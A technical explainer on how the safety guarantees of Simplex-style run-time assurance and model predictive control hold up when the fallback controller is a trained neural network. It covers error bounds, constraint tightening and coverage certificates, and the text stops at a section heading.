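# Safety guarantees when the trusted fallback model is itself learned

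## What is a trusted fallback, and what is it supposed to guarantee?

A trusted fallback is a simple, well-understood controller that can take over from a more capable one whose behaviour nobody can verify. Aircraft, industrial plants and mobile robots use this arrangement, which control engineers call run time assurance. The capable controller may be a neural network, a large optimisation program or a human pilot. It runs nearly all the time and provides the performance. Safety depends on the simple controller and on the rule for switching between the two.

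A policy is any rule that maps the current situation to an action. The *main policy* is capable but unproven, and the *fallback* is the policy that takes over from it. The *switch* selects which of the two acts at each step. A state is everything about the system that bears on its future, such as position and speed. The *safe set* contains every state from which the fallback can keep all constraints satisfied from then on.

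The classical guarantee is that the system stays safe forever, whatever the main policy does, provided the fallback is correct. That assumption is easy to accept when the fallback is a few lines of control law. But the fallback is now often a neural network trained to imitate a slower controller, a policy or human judgement, and it will differ from the original in some cases. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on where the proof relies on the fallback being correct.

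### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to help factories that kept outdated software because a bug in an upgrade could stop the plant. In one anecdote, a line manager blocks a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the control code took the whole process down, and the technician who wrote the code has since left. The standard protection, running identical programs on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help, because the vote overrode an upgrade installed on a minority of the computers and let through any bug in an upgrade installed on the majority.

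Simplex lets new software run the plant, but puts a trusted safety unit between that software and the rest of the system so that the unit can keep operation within safe states. Sha and his co-authors demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over as soon as control lapses. Members of the audience could rewrite the controller while it was running and insert any bug, and their changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

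*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) later gave an example without physics. A programmer has a slow sorting program with a correctness proof and a fast one without. The programmer runs the fast one, checks that its output is in order, which is quick, and uses the slow one if the output is wrong or late. The combined program always sorts correctly, even if the fast program only shuffles its input at random. Physical control is harder because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. The switch can instead check whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still handle.

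Sha's industrial example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complicated. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says the 777 should fly only where the old laws could keep it stable.

Fallbacks can be even simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. The main policy is the pilot, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and was diving towards the Arizona desert. Because the manoeuvre is so simple, engineers can test it exhaustively and pilots can learn to trust it.

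### The induction, and where it leans on the fallback

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints now from the smaller set of states that can keep satisfying them, and only the smaller set counts as safe. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

Suppose, for example, that the fallback is "brake as hard as possible" and that braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. From speed *v* the car needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so the safe set contains exactly the states in which the wall is at least that far away. At 20 metres per second, that distance is 40 metres. The switch checks the main policy's proposed action ten times a second. When the wall is 43 metres away, the main policy proposes to hold its speed. This would leave 41 metres after a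 tenth of a second, so the switch allows it. At 41 metres the main policy proposes the same action, but this would leave only 39 metres, so the switch hands control to the fallback. The car brakes and stops one metre short of the wall.

In general form, write *S* for the safe set. At each step the switch uses a model of the system to predict the state that would follow the main policy's action. If that state lies in *S*, the main policy acts. If not, the fallback acts. The proof that this is safe is an induction over time steps:

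1. The system starts in *S*.
2. Suppose it is in *S* now. If the main policy acts, the next state is in *S*, because the switch has just tested for that.
3. If the fallback acts, the next state is in *S* too, because the fallback never leads out of *S*.
4. So the system is in *S* at every step, and no state in *S* violates a constraint.

Line 3 relies on *invariance*, which means that a system that starts inside a set never leaves it. The argument holds whether the main policy is good, bad or even hostile, provided it cannot tamper with the switch or the fallback.

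The argument, by contrast, depends on the fallback's correctness throughout. Line 3 uses it explicitly. Line 1 uses it too, because "in *S*" means "the fallback can recover from here", so a starting state that the fallback cannot handle does not qualify. Line 2 is independent of it only for a single step. The switch let the car come to 41 metres based on what the fallback would do there, and if every later proposal fails the test, the fallback has to do it.

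If the fallback is replaced with one that brakes at 4.8 instead of 5, and *S* and the switch stay the same, the car again arrives at 41 metres doing 20 metres per second. The new fallback needs 41.7 metres to stop, so the car hits the wall at about 2.5 metres per second. The new fallback has a valid safe set of its own, slightly smaller than *S*, but it has been paired with the old fallback's safe set. The same mismatch arises when a network that imitates a verified controller is installed with that controller's safe set.

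The proof has other premises. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switch both execute correctly and on time in every control cycle. The prediction in line 2 also needs an accurate model. Real systems deviate from their models, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation invalidates any guarantee derived from the model. Designers therefore leave a margin. A common technique, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the safe set by an amount that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step, and to switch to the fallback as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

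Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps its delivery robot under the fallback for a minimum time before control can return to the main policy.

Safety margins reduce performance. Overestimating the safe set makes the system unsafe, while underestimating it makes the switch intervene unnecessarily, so the capable controller rarely runs. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, treat this as the factor that decides the practical value of a Simplex design, and they let the switch choose among several fallbacks to enlarge the region in which the main policy may act. Because a weak fallback restricts even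 a strong main policy, designers always have a reason to want a more capable fallback, but more capable fallbacks are harder to verify.

### A fallback that plans: model predictive control

Full braking is a crude fallback. A better one would steer around the obstacle or slow down gently, which requires planning. *Model predictive control* (MPC) is the standard way to plan. At each step the controller uses a model to compute a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Limits on speed, position or force are constraints in the planning problem.

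A plan that looks two seconds ahead may satisfy every constraint for those two seconds and still end at full speed a metre from the wall, leaving no room to stop. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) shows this in a small simulation. An object moves along a line at speed 10 and must not pass position 10. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds, and braking can remove at most 1 unit of speed per step. Stopping therefore takes ten steps and 2.75 units of distance, so the last position from which the object can still stop is 7.25. Fink starts the object at that edge (the tutorial gives it as 7.3) and lets the planner look only five steps ahead. Even without braking, the object would be at 9.75 after five steps, inside the limit, so the planner can satisfy the constraints without braking hard. The first five planning problems have solutions, but the fifth plan ends right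 at the limit. The sixth problem has no solution, and the solver stops with an error.

The remedy is to require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a set of states that the system can always stay within by taking permitted actions. With this requirement, Fink's controller brakes at full force from the first step, and the object stays within bounds.

This works by a second induction. Suppose the current plan is safe and ends in the terminal set, and the controller carries out its first action. The rest of that plan, plus one more action that keeps the final state inside the terminal set, is a safe plan for the next step. The planner may find a better plan, but this one is always available. So if a safe plan exists now, one will exist at every later step, a property called *recursive feasibility*. For the car, it amounts to adopting only plans that end with the car stopped or able to stop.

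Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025), in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, regard recursive feasibility as necessary for the safe deployment of mobile robots. They also point out that the terminal controller, the rule that supplies the extra action, never runs, because the proof requires only that it could. MPC therefore has its own fallback within the proof, and the proof holds only if that fallback would work. The proof also assumes that the constraints don't change. If a pedestrian steps out, the old plan plus one action may no longer be safe, so the designer has to assume something about pedestrians, for example a known region that will contain them.

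MPC can itself serve as the fallback in a Simplex design. Hobbs and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft approach in which the fallback solves an optimisation problem at each step, and a state counts as safe whenever that problem has a solution. This design is attractive because the planner both supplies the manoeuvre and tests whether a state is safe, but it is slow.

### Why anyone would learn a fallback

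MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every control interval. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues review ways to avoid this in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023). Engineers can solve the problem in advance for all states and store the answers, but the table grows exponentially with the planning horizon and soon exceeds a small controller's memory. Or they can train a neural network on the solver's answers. Evaluating the network once can be several orders of magnitude faster than solving the optimisation problem, but constraint satisfaction, stability and recursive feasibility are no longer proven unless the designer takes special steps to preserve those guarantees.

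Speed is a weaker reason to replace model predictive control (MPC) with a learned copy than it used to be. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports that current MPC in robotics solves tens or hundreds of planning problems per second. The case for a learned copy is now strongest for very fast machines, cheap processors and the forms of MPC that plan for many possible disturbances at once.

Often, however, no verified controller exists to copy. The guarantees above need an invariant set, and *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes such sets as extremely hard to compute when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear, as they are for most real machines. An approximate set is easier to compute but does not ensure recursive feasibility. A robot in an unfamiliar warehouse also discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safe set changes with every new observation, and computing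 that set exactly takes seconds to minutes even for robots with only a few state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore trains networks on exact solutions for representative environments and runs the networks as the robot moves.

Other tasks have no equations to start from. Whether a reply contains dangerous advice, or a code change hides a backdoor, is a question in natural language, with no position or speed from which to calculate a braking distance. Developers have to rely on human judgement, which is slow, or on models trained on it. In AI oversight, the fallback is often a weaker, better-understood language model that reviews or replaces the actions of a stronger model that developers trust less. The weaker model is also a product of training, and developers trust it because it is familiar and has been tested,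 without proof that it is safe.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) prefer to avoid a learned fallback. They want large general-purpose models to act as assistants in physical systems, with a verified safe controller underneath, as in Simplex. That seems right for a delivery robot, which can usually brake. It is much less clear what the verified controller would be for a system that writes sentences or edits programs.

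### Four things that "guarantee" can mean

When the fallback is learned, people still use the word "guarantee", but often for a weaker claim than the induction provides. They use it for at least four claims, which for the car would be as follows.

- *From every state in the safe set, the car never hits the wall.* This is what the classical induction delivers. A single counterexample refutes it.
- *The car fails to stop in at most 1% of cases, and the confidence in that figure is 99%.* The 1% is the violation probability, ε, and it refers to cases drawn from a particular distribution. The 99% is the confidence, 1−δ, and it allows for an unlucky test sample. If the car meets a different mixture of cases on the road, the statement no longer applies to it.
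- *The learned fallback performs at most so much worse than the controller it imitates.* This is a claim relative to another policy. If the original hits walls, a faithful copy will too.
- *In ten thousand test runs the car never hit the wall.* This is a record of what happened. Turning it into a claim about the next run takes further assumptions.

Gonzalez Arango and colleagues similarly sort neural replacements for MPC by whether they preserve the original guarantees strictly, with some probability, or not at all. A controller in the last group may have an excellent test record, but Zheng and colleagues caution that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system will behave correctly, or fail safely when conditions change.

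The differences matter most where failures have serious consequences. In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of 10⁻⁹, or roughly one failure in a billion flight hours. A bound of 1% is not directly comparable, because it may count only the times when the fallback takes over, which may be rare. Someone still has to establish how rare they are and whether the test cases resembled them.

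### Three parts that can be learned

Designers train safe sets and switches as well as fallbacks, and using a learned version of each undermines a different step of the induction.

A learned safe set undermines line 1 because the system may start in a state that the network places inside *S* although no recovery exists. The switch and the fallback then both rely on an incorrect safe set. A learned switch undermines line 2. Even with an exact safe set and a perfect fallback, a switch that wrongly accepts one proposal can let the main policy take the system out of *S*, where no guarantee applies.

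A learned fallback undermines line 3. The system is in *S* and the switch correctly invokes the fallback, but the fallback's action differs slightly from the one in the proof. Some designs avoid relying on line 3 by checking each of the fallback's plans before using it. Without such a check, safety depends on the size of the difference. For example, a car that stops with a metre to spare could still stop in time with slightly weaker brakes, but not with much weaker ones.

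## How large an error can the fallback make before the guarantee fails?

In the car example, the fallback with the weaker brakes hit the wall because the switch still used the safe set computed for the stronger brakes. This is easy to fix if the engineer knows in advance how much weaker the brakes can be. Computing the safe set for a braking strength of 4.8 instead of 5 makes the switch intervene 1.7 metres earlier at 20 metres per second, and any network whose braking falls short of 5 by at most 0.2 then stops the car in time.

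The engineer only has to know how large the network's error can get, not when or why it will err. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) built a general method on this idea in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. Before any training, they fix a tolerated error, η, and design an MPC controller that keeps its guarantees even when every action is disturbed by up to η. They then train a network to imitate that controller. If the network's action is within η of the controller's in every state, the difference is a disturbance the controller can already withstand, so the guarantees carry over to the network. The proof uses no facts about the network's weights or architecture.

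The network has to imitate this specially designed controller because an ordinary one may tolerate no error at all. In Fink's simulation, only full braking could stop the object in time, so a copy that braked at 99% of full force would have crossed the limit. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, 2019) states more generally that when a system has hard limits on its state, the natural robustness of MPC can be arbitrarily small or nonexistent. The designer therefore has to add a margin, and its size depends on how far an error can spread.

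### How an error spreads along a plan

An MPC controller plans several steps ahead, so an error in the current action also affects the rest of the plan. Two Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, limit this effect. If an action is off by some amount, the next state is off by at most *L*ᵤ times that amount. If two copies of the system start some distance apart and take the same action, they are at most *L*ₓ times that distance apart one step later.

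Suppose that every action is off by at most η. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, build up the total deviation one step at a time:

- After one step, the state is off by at most *L*ᵤη.
- After two steps, that first deviation has grown to at most *L*ₓ*L*ᵤη, and the second action has added up to *L*ᵤη more.
- After *n* steps, the deviation is at most *L*ᵤη(1 + *L*ₓ + *L*ₓ² + … + *L*ₓⁿ⁻¹).

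The sum in brackets is a geometric series, so the state after *n* steps lies within a radius

*r*ₙ = *L*ᵤ · η · (*L*ₓⁿ − 1) / (*L*ₓ − 1)

of the predicted one. If *L*ₓ is exactly 1, the series adds up to *n* and the radius grows in proportion to the number of steps. If *L*ₓ is below 1, the radius levels off. If it is above 1, the radius can grow geometrically, like a debt with compound interest.

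The planner then uses stricter limits than the real ones, which is called constraint tightening. It must keep its predicted state for step *n* at least *r*ₙ inside the real limits. It must also keep every planned action at least η inside the action limits, so the machine can still carry out the network's slightly different action. The current state needs no margin, since *r*₀ is zero.

### The induction with an imperfect fallback

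The earlier proof of recursive feasibility reused the rest of the old plan, so it relied on the system arriving exactly where that plan predicted. Now the system can arrive up to *L*ᵤη away. The proof still works, and this version follows Yu and colleagues. Suppose a plan satisfying all the tightened constraints exists from the current state.

1. The network's action differs from the plan's first action by at most η. The planned action was at least η inside the limits, so the network's action is within them.
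2. The next state is at most *L*ᵤη from the predicted one.
3. Replay the rest of the old plan from this new state. The gap can grow by a factor of *L*ₓ at each step, so after *i* further steps it is at most *L*ₓⁱ*L*ᵤη.
4. That point was step *i*+1 of the old plan, where the predicted state had a margin of *r*ᵢ₊₁. Subtracting the gap leaves exactly *r*ᵢ, the margin that the new plan needs at its step *i*.
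5. The old plan ended in a terminal set that the designer has also shrunk. The replayed plan ends in or just outside that smaller set, and one action of the terminal controller brings it back in. This action completes the new plan.
6. A plan with all its margins therefore exists at the next state, and the argument starts again from there.

Step 4 explains the tightening formula. If *L*ₓ = 1.05 and *L*ᵤη = 0.15, the first two margins are 0.15 and 0.3075. The old plan's second predicted state, which has a margin of 0.3075, becomes the new plan's first. A single error can move that state by up to 1.05 × 0.15 = 0.1575, which leaves the 0.15 margin that the first step requires. Each time the system moves one step along a plan, the margin shrinks by the most that one error can move the predicted state.

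The current state is always the start of a valid plan, and every valid plan starts within the real limits, so the system never breaks a constraint. The system doesn't have to compute these plans while it runs, because the network supplies the actions and the proof depends only on a plan existing.

The argument requires the network's error to stay within η in every state the system visits, which is hard to establish. After a single larger error, the next state may have no valid plan. Step 5 also sets an upper limit on η, because the terminal controller can correct only so large a gap in one action. In Hertneck and colleagues' procedure, the designer checks this condition and reduces η if it fails.

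An error above the tolerated level η ends the guarantee but does not necessarily cause an accident. In Yu and colleagues' simulations, about 9% of sampled runs exceeded η at some point, yet none of 500,000 runs broke a constraint. The bound assumes that every error has the maximum size and all push in the same harmful direction, which rarely happens.

For a Simplex design, the most useful result is a corollary in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026), which the paper states for the robust controller and then extends to the network. The corollary concerns the set of states from which the tightened planning problem has a solution. A system that starts in this set stays in it as long as the network's errors remain within the tolerance, so the set can serve as *S* in the Simplex induction. Because this is a safe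 set for the learned fallback itself, errors included, the designer doesn't have to borrow the original controller's safe set. It is usually smaller than the original controller's set, so the main policy has less room to act.

The tolerance covers only errors in the action. Yu and colleagues assume that the controller measures the state exactly and without delay. Wind, sensor noise and errors in the model also make the system deviate from its plan, and the designer has to account for them in the same margin.

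### Staying near the target instead of reaching it

An MPC controller normally guarantees that the system respects its constraints and converges to a target, such as a set temperature or a hovering height. A learned copy keeps the full constraint guarantee, but its convergence guarantee is weaker.

The proof of convergence follows the cost of the plan, a number that grows with the distance from the target. Under the exact controller, this cost falls at every step until the system arrives. Yu and colleagues show in their Theorem 5 what the network's errors change. If *x* is the distance from the target, the change in cost from one step to the next is at most

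−*q* · *x*² + *c*(η).

The first term is the progress the controller makes, where *q* is a constant from the cost function. The second term, *c*(η), is the most the errors can add, and it shrinks to zero as η does. Far from the target, the progress is larger than the errors, so the system moves closer. Once the distance falls to about √(*c*(η)/*q*), the errors can cancel the progress. The system ends up in a region around the target and may drift inside it indefinitely.

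Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, calculate the size of that region. They bound how far the cost of the network's plan exceeds that of the best plan, and split this bound into two parts. One part is proportional to the squared distance from the target. If it is small enough, it slows the approach but does not by itself keep the system from reaching the target. The other part is a constant, β, that does not shrink as the system gets closer. In the long run the distance from the target is at most √(β/(*a*(1−ρ))), where *a* links the cost to the squared distance and ρ is the factor by which the cost would shrink at each step without β. Cutting β to a quarter halves this limit, and with β at zero the system converges fully. The result applies only if the network's plans satisfy the constraints, and Wang and colleagues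 add a separate correction procedure for that.

This loss is usually acceptable for a fallback, because its main job is to keep the system within its limits. A drone that hovers ten centimetres from its target height is still within those limits. A spacecraft that has to dock may need more precision.

Full convergence is possible if a simple, proven controller takes over near the target. In Theorem 6 of Yu and colleagues, the network acts until the system enters the terminal set, and then a linear feedback law takes over, with a command that is a fixed multiple of the state. Outside the terminal set, the distance from the target exceeds some minimum, so the progress per step also exceeds some minimum. If the errors always add less to the cost function than this minimum progress, the cost function still falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, and the system must reach the terminal set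 in finite time. A standard proof that doesn't involve the network shows that the linear law then brings the system to the target. Hertneck and colleagues had already suggested the same handover in a remark.

So the learned fallback gets a classical fallback of its own, a linear control law that only has to work in a region small enough for engineers to verify it. The drawback is that the limit on the learned fallback's error can be very strict. Yu and colleagues' example is an unstable system with two state variables and actions between −2 and 2. To satisfy the condition for convergence, they had to set the tolerated error at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the action range. They also warn that switching from the network to the linear law may jolt the system.

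### What the margin costs: a drone

Alsmeier and colleagues give an example with a much larger tolerated error. A one-kilogram drone moves vertically. Its altitude must stay between −20 and 40 metres and its velocity between −25 and 25 metres per second, and its thrust can range from −30 to 30 newtons. The controller plans 30 steps of 0.05 seconds. A first trial network made errors of up to about 2 newtons, so they set the tolerated error at 3 newtons.

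For this drone *L*ₓ is 1.05 and *L*ᵤ is 0.05. An error of 3 newtons can therefore move the next state by 0.15, and a small allowance for other disturbances raises this to 0.151. The last predicted state before the end of the plan is at step 29, where the radius is

*r*₂₉ = 0.151 × (1.05²⁹ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 9.41.

The planner has to keep this distance from both ends of each range. At that step, the permitted altitudes shrink from a span of 60 metres to about 41 (about 31% less), and the permitted velocities from 50 metres per second to about 31 (about 37% less). Alsmeier and colleagues call this tightening substantial and chose 30 steps as a compromise between looking further ahead and leaving the planner enough room.

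The same formula gives a radius of 1.9 at step 10, 5.0 at step 20 and 18.2 at step 40. At step 46, which is 2.3 seconds ahead, the radius passes 25 and no velocity satisfies the tightened limits. If the plan extends that far, the planning problem has no solution from any state, so the guarantee covers no states.

Most of this margin protects against deviations that can't occur. A thrust error of 3 newtons on a one-kilogram drone, sustained for all 29 steps, changes its velocity by at most 4.35 metres per second and its altitude by about 3 metres. The margin is 9.41 for each. It is this large because *L*ₓ is a single number for the worst direction anywhere in the permitted range, and the formula applies it again at every step.

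The choice of η adds to the waste. In 100 simulated flights, the final network's error never exceeded 1.35 newtons, less than half of η. With η set to 1.35, the radius at step 29 would have been about 4.3. But the designer has to choose η before training, because the network learns from a controller that already includes the margin. Training may never get the error below an η that is too small, while an η that is too large makes that controller overcautious. Yu and colleagues handle this by trial and error. They enlarge the data set or the network after each failed attempt, and if that doesn't help, they raise η or lower the required level of assurance.

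### Why long plans tolerate so little

Hertneck and colleagues use a chemical reactor as a test case. The controller adjusts the flow of coolant, which can range from 0 to 2, and plans 180 steps ahead. Their guarantee holds for errors up to 5.1 × 10⁻³. They also considered a method that Pin and colleagues published in 2013, which tightens the constraints using a Lipschitz constant. On the same reactor, that method would allow an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹.

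No network can meet that tolerance. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds a number like 0.785, the coolant flow at the reactor's target, at around the sixteenth decimal place, so even a perfect copy of the controller would exceed the tolerance. Tolerances this small arise because errors compound. An error that grew by 70% per step would increase by a factor of more than 10⁴¹ over 180 steps, so it would have to start out smaller than the final allowed error by about that factor.

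| Example | Steps planned | Tolerated error | Share of action range | Cut in state limits at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin and colleagues' method, coolant reactor | 180 | at most 10⁻⁴¹ | practically zero | not given |
| Hertneck and colleagues, coolant reactor | 180 | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.26% | about 27% |
| Yu and colleagues, unstable test system | 5 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0065% | under 0.02% |
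| Alsmeier and colleagues, drone | 30 | 3 newtons | 5% | about 31% and 37% |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, four-substance reactor | 10 | 0.05 moles per litre | 10% | about 25% |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because the other systems have different dynamics and different limiting factors. Yu and colleagues chose a small tolerance for the sake of convergence, and with only five steps the tightening has little effect; only 95 points on a fine grid of starting states lost their solution. In the four-substance reactor, deviations can grow by 11% per step, so ten steps are enough to remove a quarter of the range.

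The Lipschitz formula is so pessimistic because it assumes that nobody corrects a deviation before the end of the plan. It follows the old plan blindly from the wrong starting point. A real controller measures the state at every step and steers back, and a proof can take credit for that. The designer shows that some feedback law exists that pulls the system towards its planned path and shrinks the distance to it by a factor ρ below 1 at each step. If each new error adds at most *w*, the radius after *n* steps is

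*w* · (1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ),

and it can never exceed *w*/(1 − ρ), however long the plan. Köhler and colleagues contrast this with the Lipschitz-based methods, in which the radius can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Benders and colleagues also rely on this finite limit when they tighten constraints for mobile robots. In the drone example, feedback that shrank deviations by 5% per step, where the formula now lets them grow by 5%, would reduce the radius at step 29 from 9.41 to about 2.3.

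Even very weak contraction limits how much errors accumulate. In Hertneck and colleagues' reactor, deviations shrink by less than 0.5% per step, and each error uses up 0.22% of the permitted range. The limits tighten by about 27% after 180 steps and would never tighten by much more than 50%. If deviations grew by 5% per step, as in the drone's formula, the same errors would use up the entire range after 65 steps.

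The feedback law often appears only in the proof. Köhler and colleagues' method uses a few numbers that describe the law's effect, so engineers can apply it even if the law is too complicated to write down. Finding the contraction rate takes about as much computation as finding a Lipschitz constant, according to *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (2019).

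The feedback has to contract the errors, though, and adding a feedback controller does not ensure this. Alsmeier and colleagues mention feedback as a possible improvement to their method, but say they would have to prove the contraction separately. Feedback also uses part of the action range, since the machine needs some thrust or coolant in reserve for corrections. And when disturbances grow as the system strays from its path, the contraction has to outpace that growth. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) accounts for both effects by computing the margin along with the path. The margin shrinks at the contraction rate, minus a term for the growth of the disturbance, and widens where the model is less certain.

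### Measuring an error by its effect

A limit on the error in the action treats all errors of the same size alike, although some hardly change the system's state. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) therefore limits the difference between the state that would follow the network's action and the state that would follow the original controller's action. It measures this difference with the same function that it uses to prove contraction, so deviations that the feedback removes easily count for less.

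This also lets the designer measure the network's errors and the model's errors on the same scale. The designer fixes the total disturbance that the controller can withstand, subtracts an allowance for the model's errors, and leaves the rest for the network's errors. On their robot arm, Nubert and colleagues observed model errors of up to 0.06 and designed for 0.1 as a precaution. A more accurate model would leave a larger allowance for the network.

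The network ran about 200 times faster than the original controller, taking a millisecond per action. But after training on some 50 million examples, it met the less strict test at only about 90% of the sampled points. In the reported experiments, the arm's only failures were that it sometimes exceeded its acceleration limits, which Nubert and colleagues attribute mainly to strong feedback combined with measurement noise. They accept that 90% is too low for a high-probability guarantee over whole movements, because a movement passes through many states and the induction needs the error to be within the tolerance in all of them.

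## Can the error be bounded at every state?

Nubert and colleagues tested a network at sample points, which leaves the states between those points unchecked. But if the network and the controller it imitates both change their actions only gradually from one state to the next, a good match at one state implies a fairly good match nearby. If the points are close enough together, the error is therefore bounded at every state. Alsmeier and colleagues turn this argument into a condition on the training data, which they call coverage.

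### The coverage certificate

The condition involves four numbers. One is the tolerated error η, and another, η_data, is the network's largest error on its training points. The other two, L_MPC and L_NN, are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network, which limit how fast their actions can change with the state. The condition is that every state lies within a distance

δ = (η − η_data) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

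of some training point. The network's error is then at most η everywhere.

The proof takes any state *x* and a training point *x*\* within δ of it, and gets from the controller's action at *x* to the network's action at *x* in three steps:

- The controller's actions at *x* and at *x*\* differ by at most L_MPC · δ.
- At *x*\*, the controller's action and the network's action differ by at most η_data, because *x*\* is a training point.
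- The network's actions at *x*\* and at *x* differ by at most L_NN · δ.

By the triangle inequality, the total difference is at most the sum of the three, which is (L_MPC + L_NN) · δ + η_data. Substituting the formula for δ gives η.

The proof uses no statistics and does not assume that the network generalises well. A designer can satisfy the condition with fewer points if the tolerated error is larger, the network fits its data better or either function is flatter. However, a larger tolerated error requires tightening the constraints more.

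### A reactor with four state variables

Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor. Its state is the concentrations of four substances, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre. The controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50. The tolerated error is 0.05. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

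With L_MPC estimated at 3.1531, L_NN limited to 3.5 and an error of 0.01 allowed on the training data, the radius is 0.04/6.6531, or about 0.0060. At that distance from a training point, the controller's action can change by 0.019 and the network's by 0.021, and the training error of 0.01 brings the total to 0.05. Covering the region in which the planning problem has a solution took 6,417,883 training points, and the original controller had to compute its action at each of them.

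The trained network's largest error on these points was 0.0014, well below the permitted 0.01. Alsmeier and colleagues then simulated 100 runs of 160 steps from new starting states, some deliberately close to the edge of the region. Across these 16,000 evaluations, the largest error was 0.000862, and the reactor never violated a constraint. The network took an average of 0.59 milliseconds per action, about 35 times faster than MPC at 20.73 milliseconds. Most demonstrations of such methods are also simulations, according to Gonzalez Arango and colleagues.

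The largest error seen was 58 times smaller than the permitted one. Much of this gap comes from adding the two Lipschitz constants, which assumes that the network's action could rise at its maximum rate where the controller's falls at its maximum rate. A network that imitates a controller well mostly rises and falls with it, and the bound only requires a limit on how fast the difference between them can change. If that rate were known to be at most 0.5, for example, the radius would be 0.08, and about 200 points would be enough instead of 6.4 million. For MPC with a linear model, this rate can be computed exactly, but Wang and colleagues report that extending such results to nonlinear MPC has been difficult.

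### How much does "certified" cover?

The limit on the network's Lipschitz constant is proved. Each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a known factor, so the product of these factors limits how much the whole network can stretch it. After every training step, the training program computes this product and scales down all the weights if it exceeds 3.5. The final network's product was 3.4999.

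The controller's Lipschitz constant, L_MPC, is only an estimate. Alsmeier and colleagues derived it by shifting the state by 10⁻⁴ around each of 10,000 points and recording how much the controller's action changed. But the steepest slope in a sample is a lower limit on the true constant, and the proof requires an upper limit. If the controller reacts more sharply somewhere between the sampled points, the radius is too large and the error bound may fail there.

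The reactor design adds no margin to this estimate, but it has some slack because the network fitted its data better than planned. With the error achieved on the training data, the proof would still hold if L_MPC were as high as 4.6, 45% above the estimate. In the two-state drone example, the estimate was 19.887 and the proof would hold up to about 25. So a moderate underestimate would not invalidate either proof, but the experiments can't rule out a larger one.

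Some of the other inputs are estimates too. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated numerically how fast the reactor itself can change, and that estimate determines how much they tighten the constraints. They approximated the region with a grid of 194,481 points, of which 60,626 had a usable solution.

The theorem also requires the state and the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth region of the controller, because the output of a nonlinear MPC controller can jump. When a car is heading straight for a post, for example, shifting its position by a millimetre may switch the best plan from passing on the left to passing on the right. A training point on the other side of that switch gives the wrong action, however close it is. If the training points cover both sides of a large jump, no network with a limited Lipschitz constant can fit them all, so the designer will notice the problem during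 training. A small region that falls entirely between the training points is more dangerous, because the designer cannot detect it from the data. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that these regions can have any shape and that dense coverage alone does not guarantee a training point in each one.

A related assumption is that, when several plans are locally optimal, the solver chooses among them consistently as the state changes.

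The theorem holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The controller may behave badly on a set of states with zero volume, such as the line directly in front of the post. Random noise with a continuous distribution has probability zero of putting the system exactly on such a line at any step. This is a much milder qualification than a violation probability of 1%. However, it requires the disturbances to be random, because an adversary who could choose them might steer the system onto the line.

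The implication is therefore proved, but one of its main premises is an estimate of the controller's Lipschitz constant. For a fallback that will run for years, that estimate is the first part of the certificate to fix.

### What each extra state variable costs

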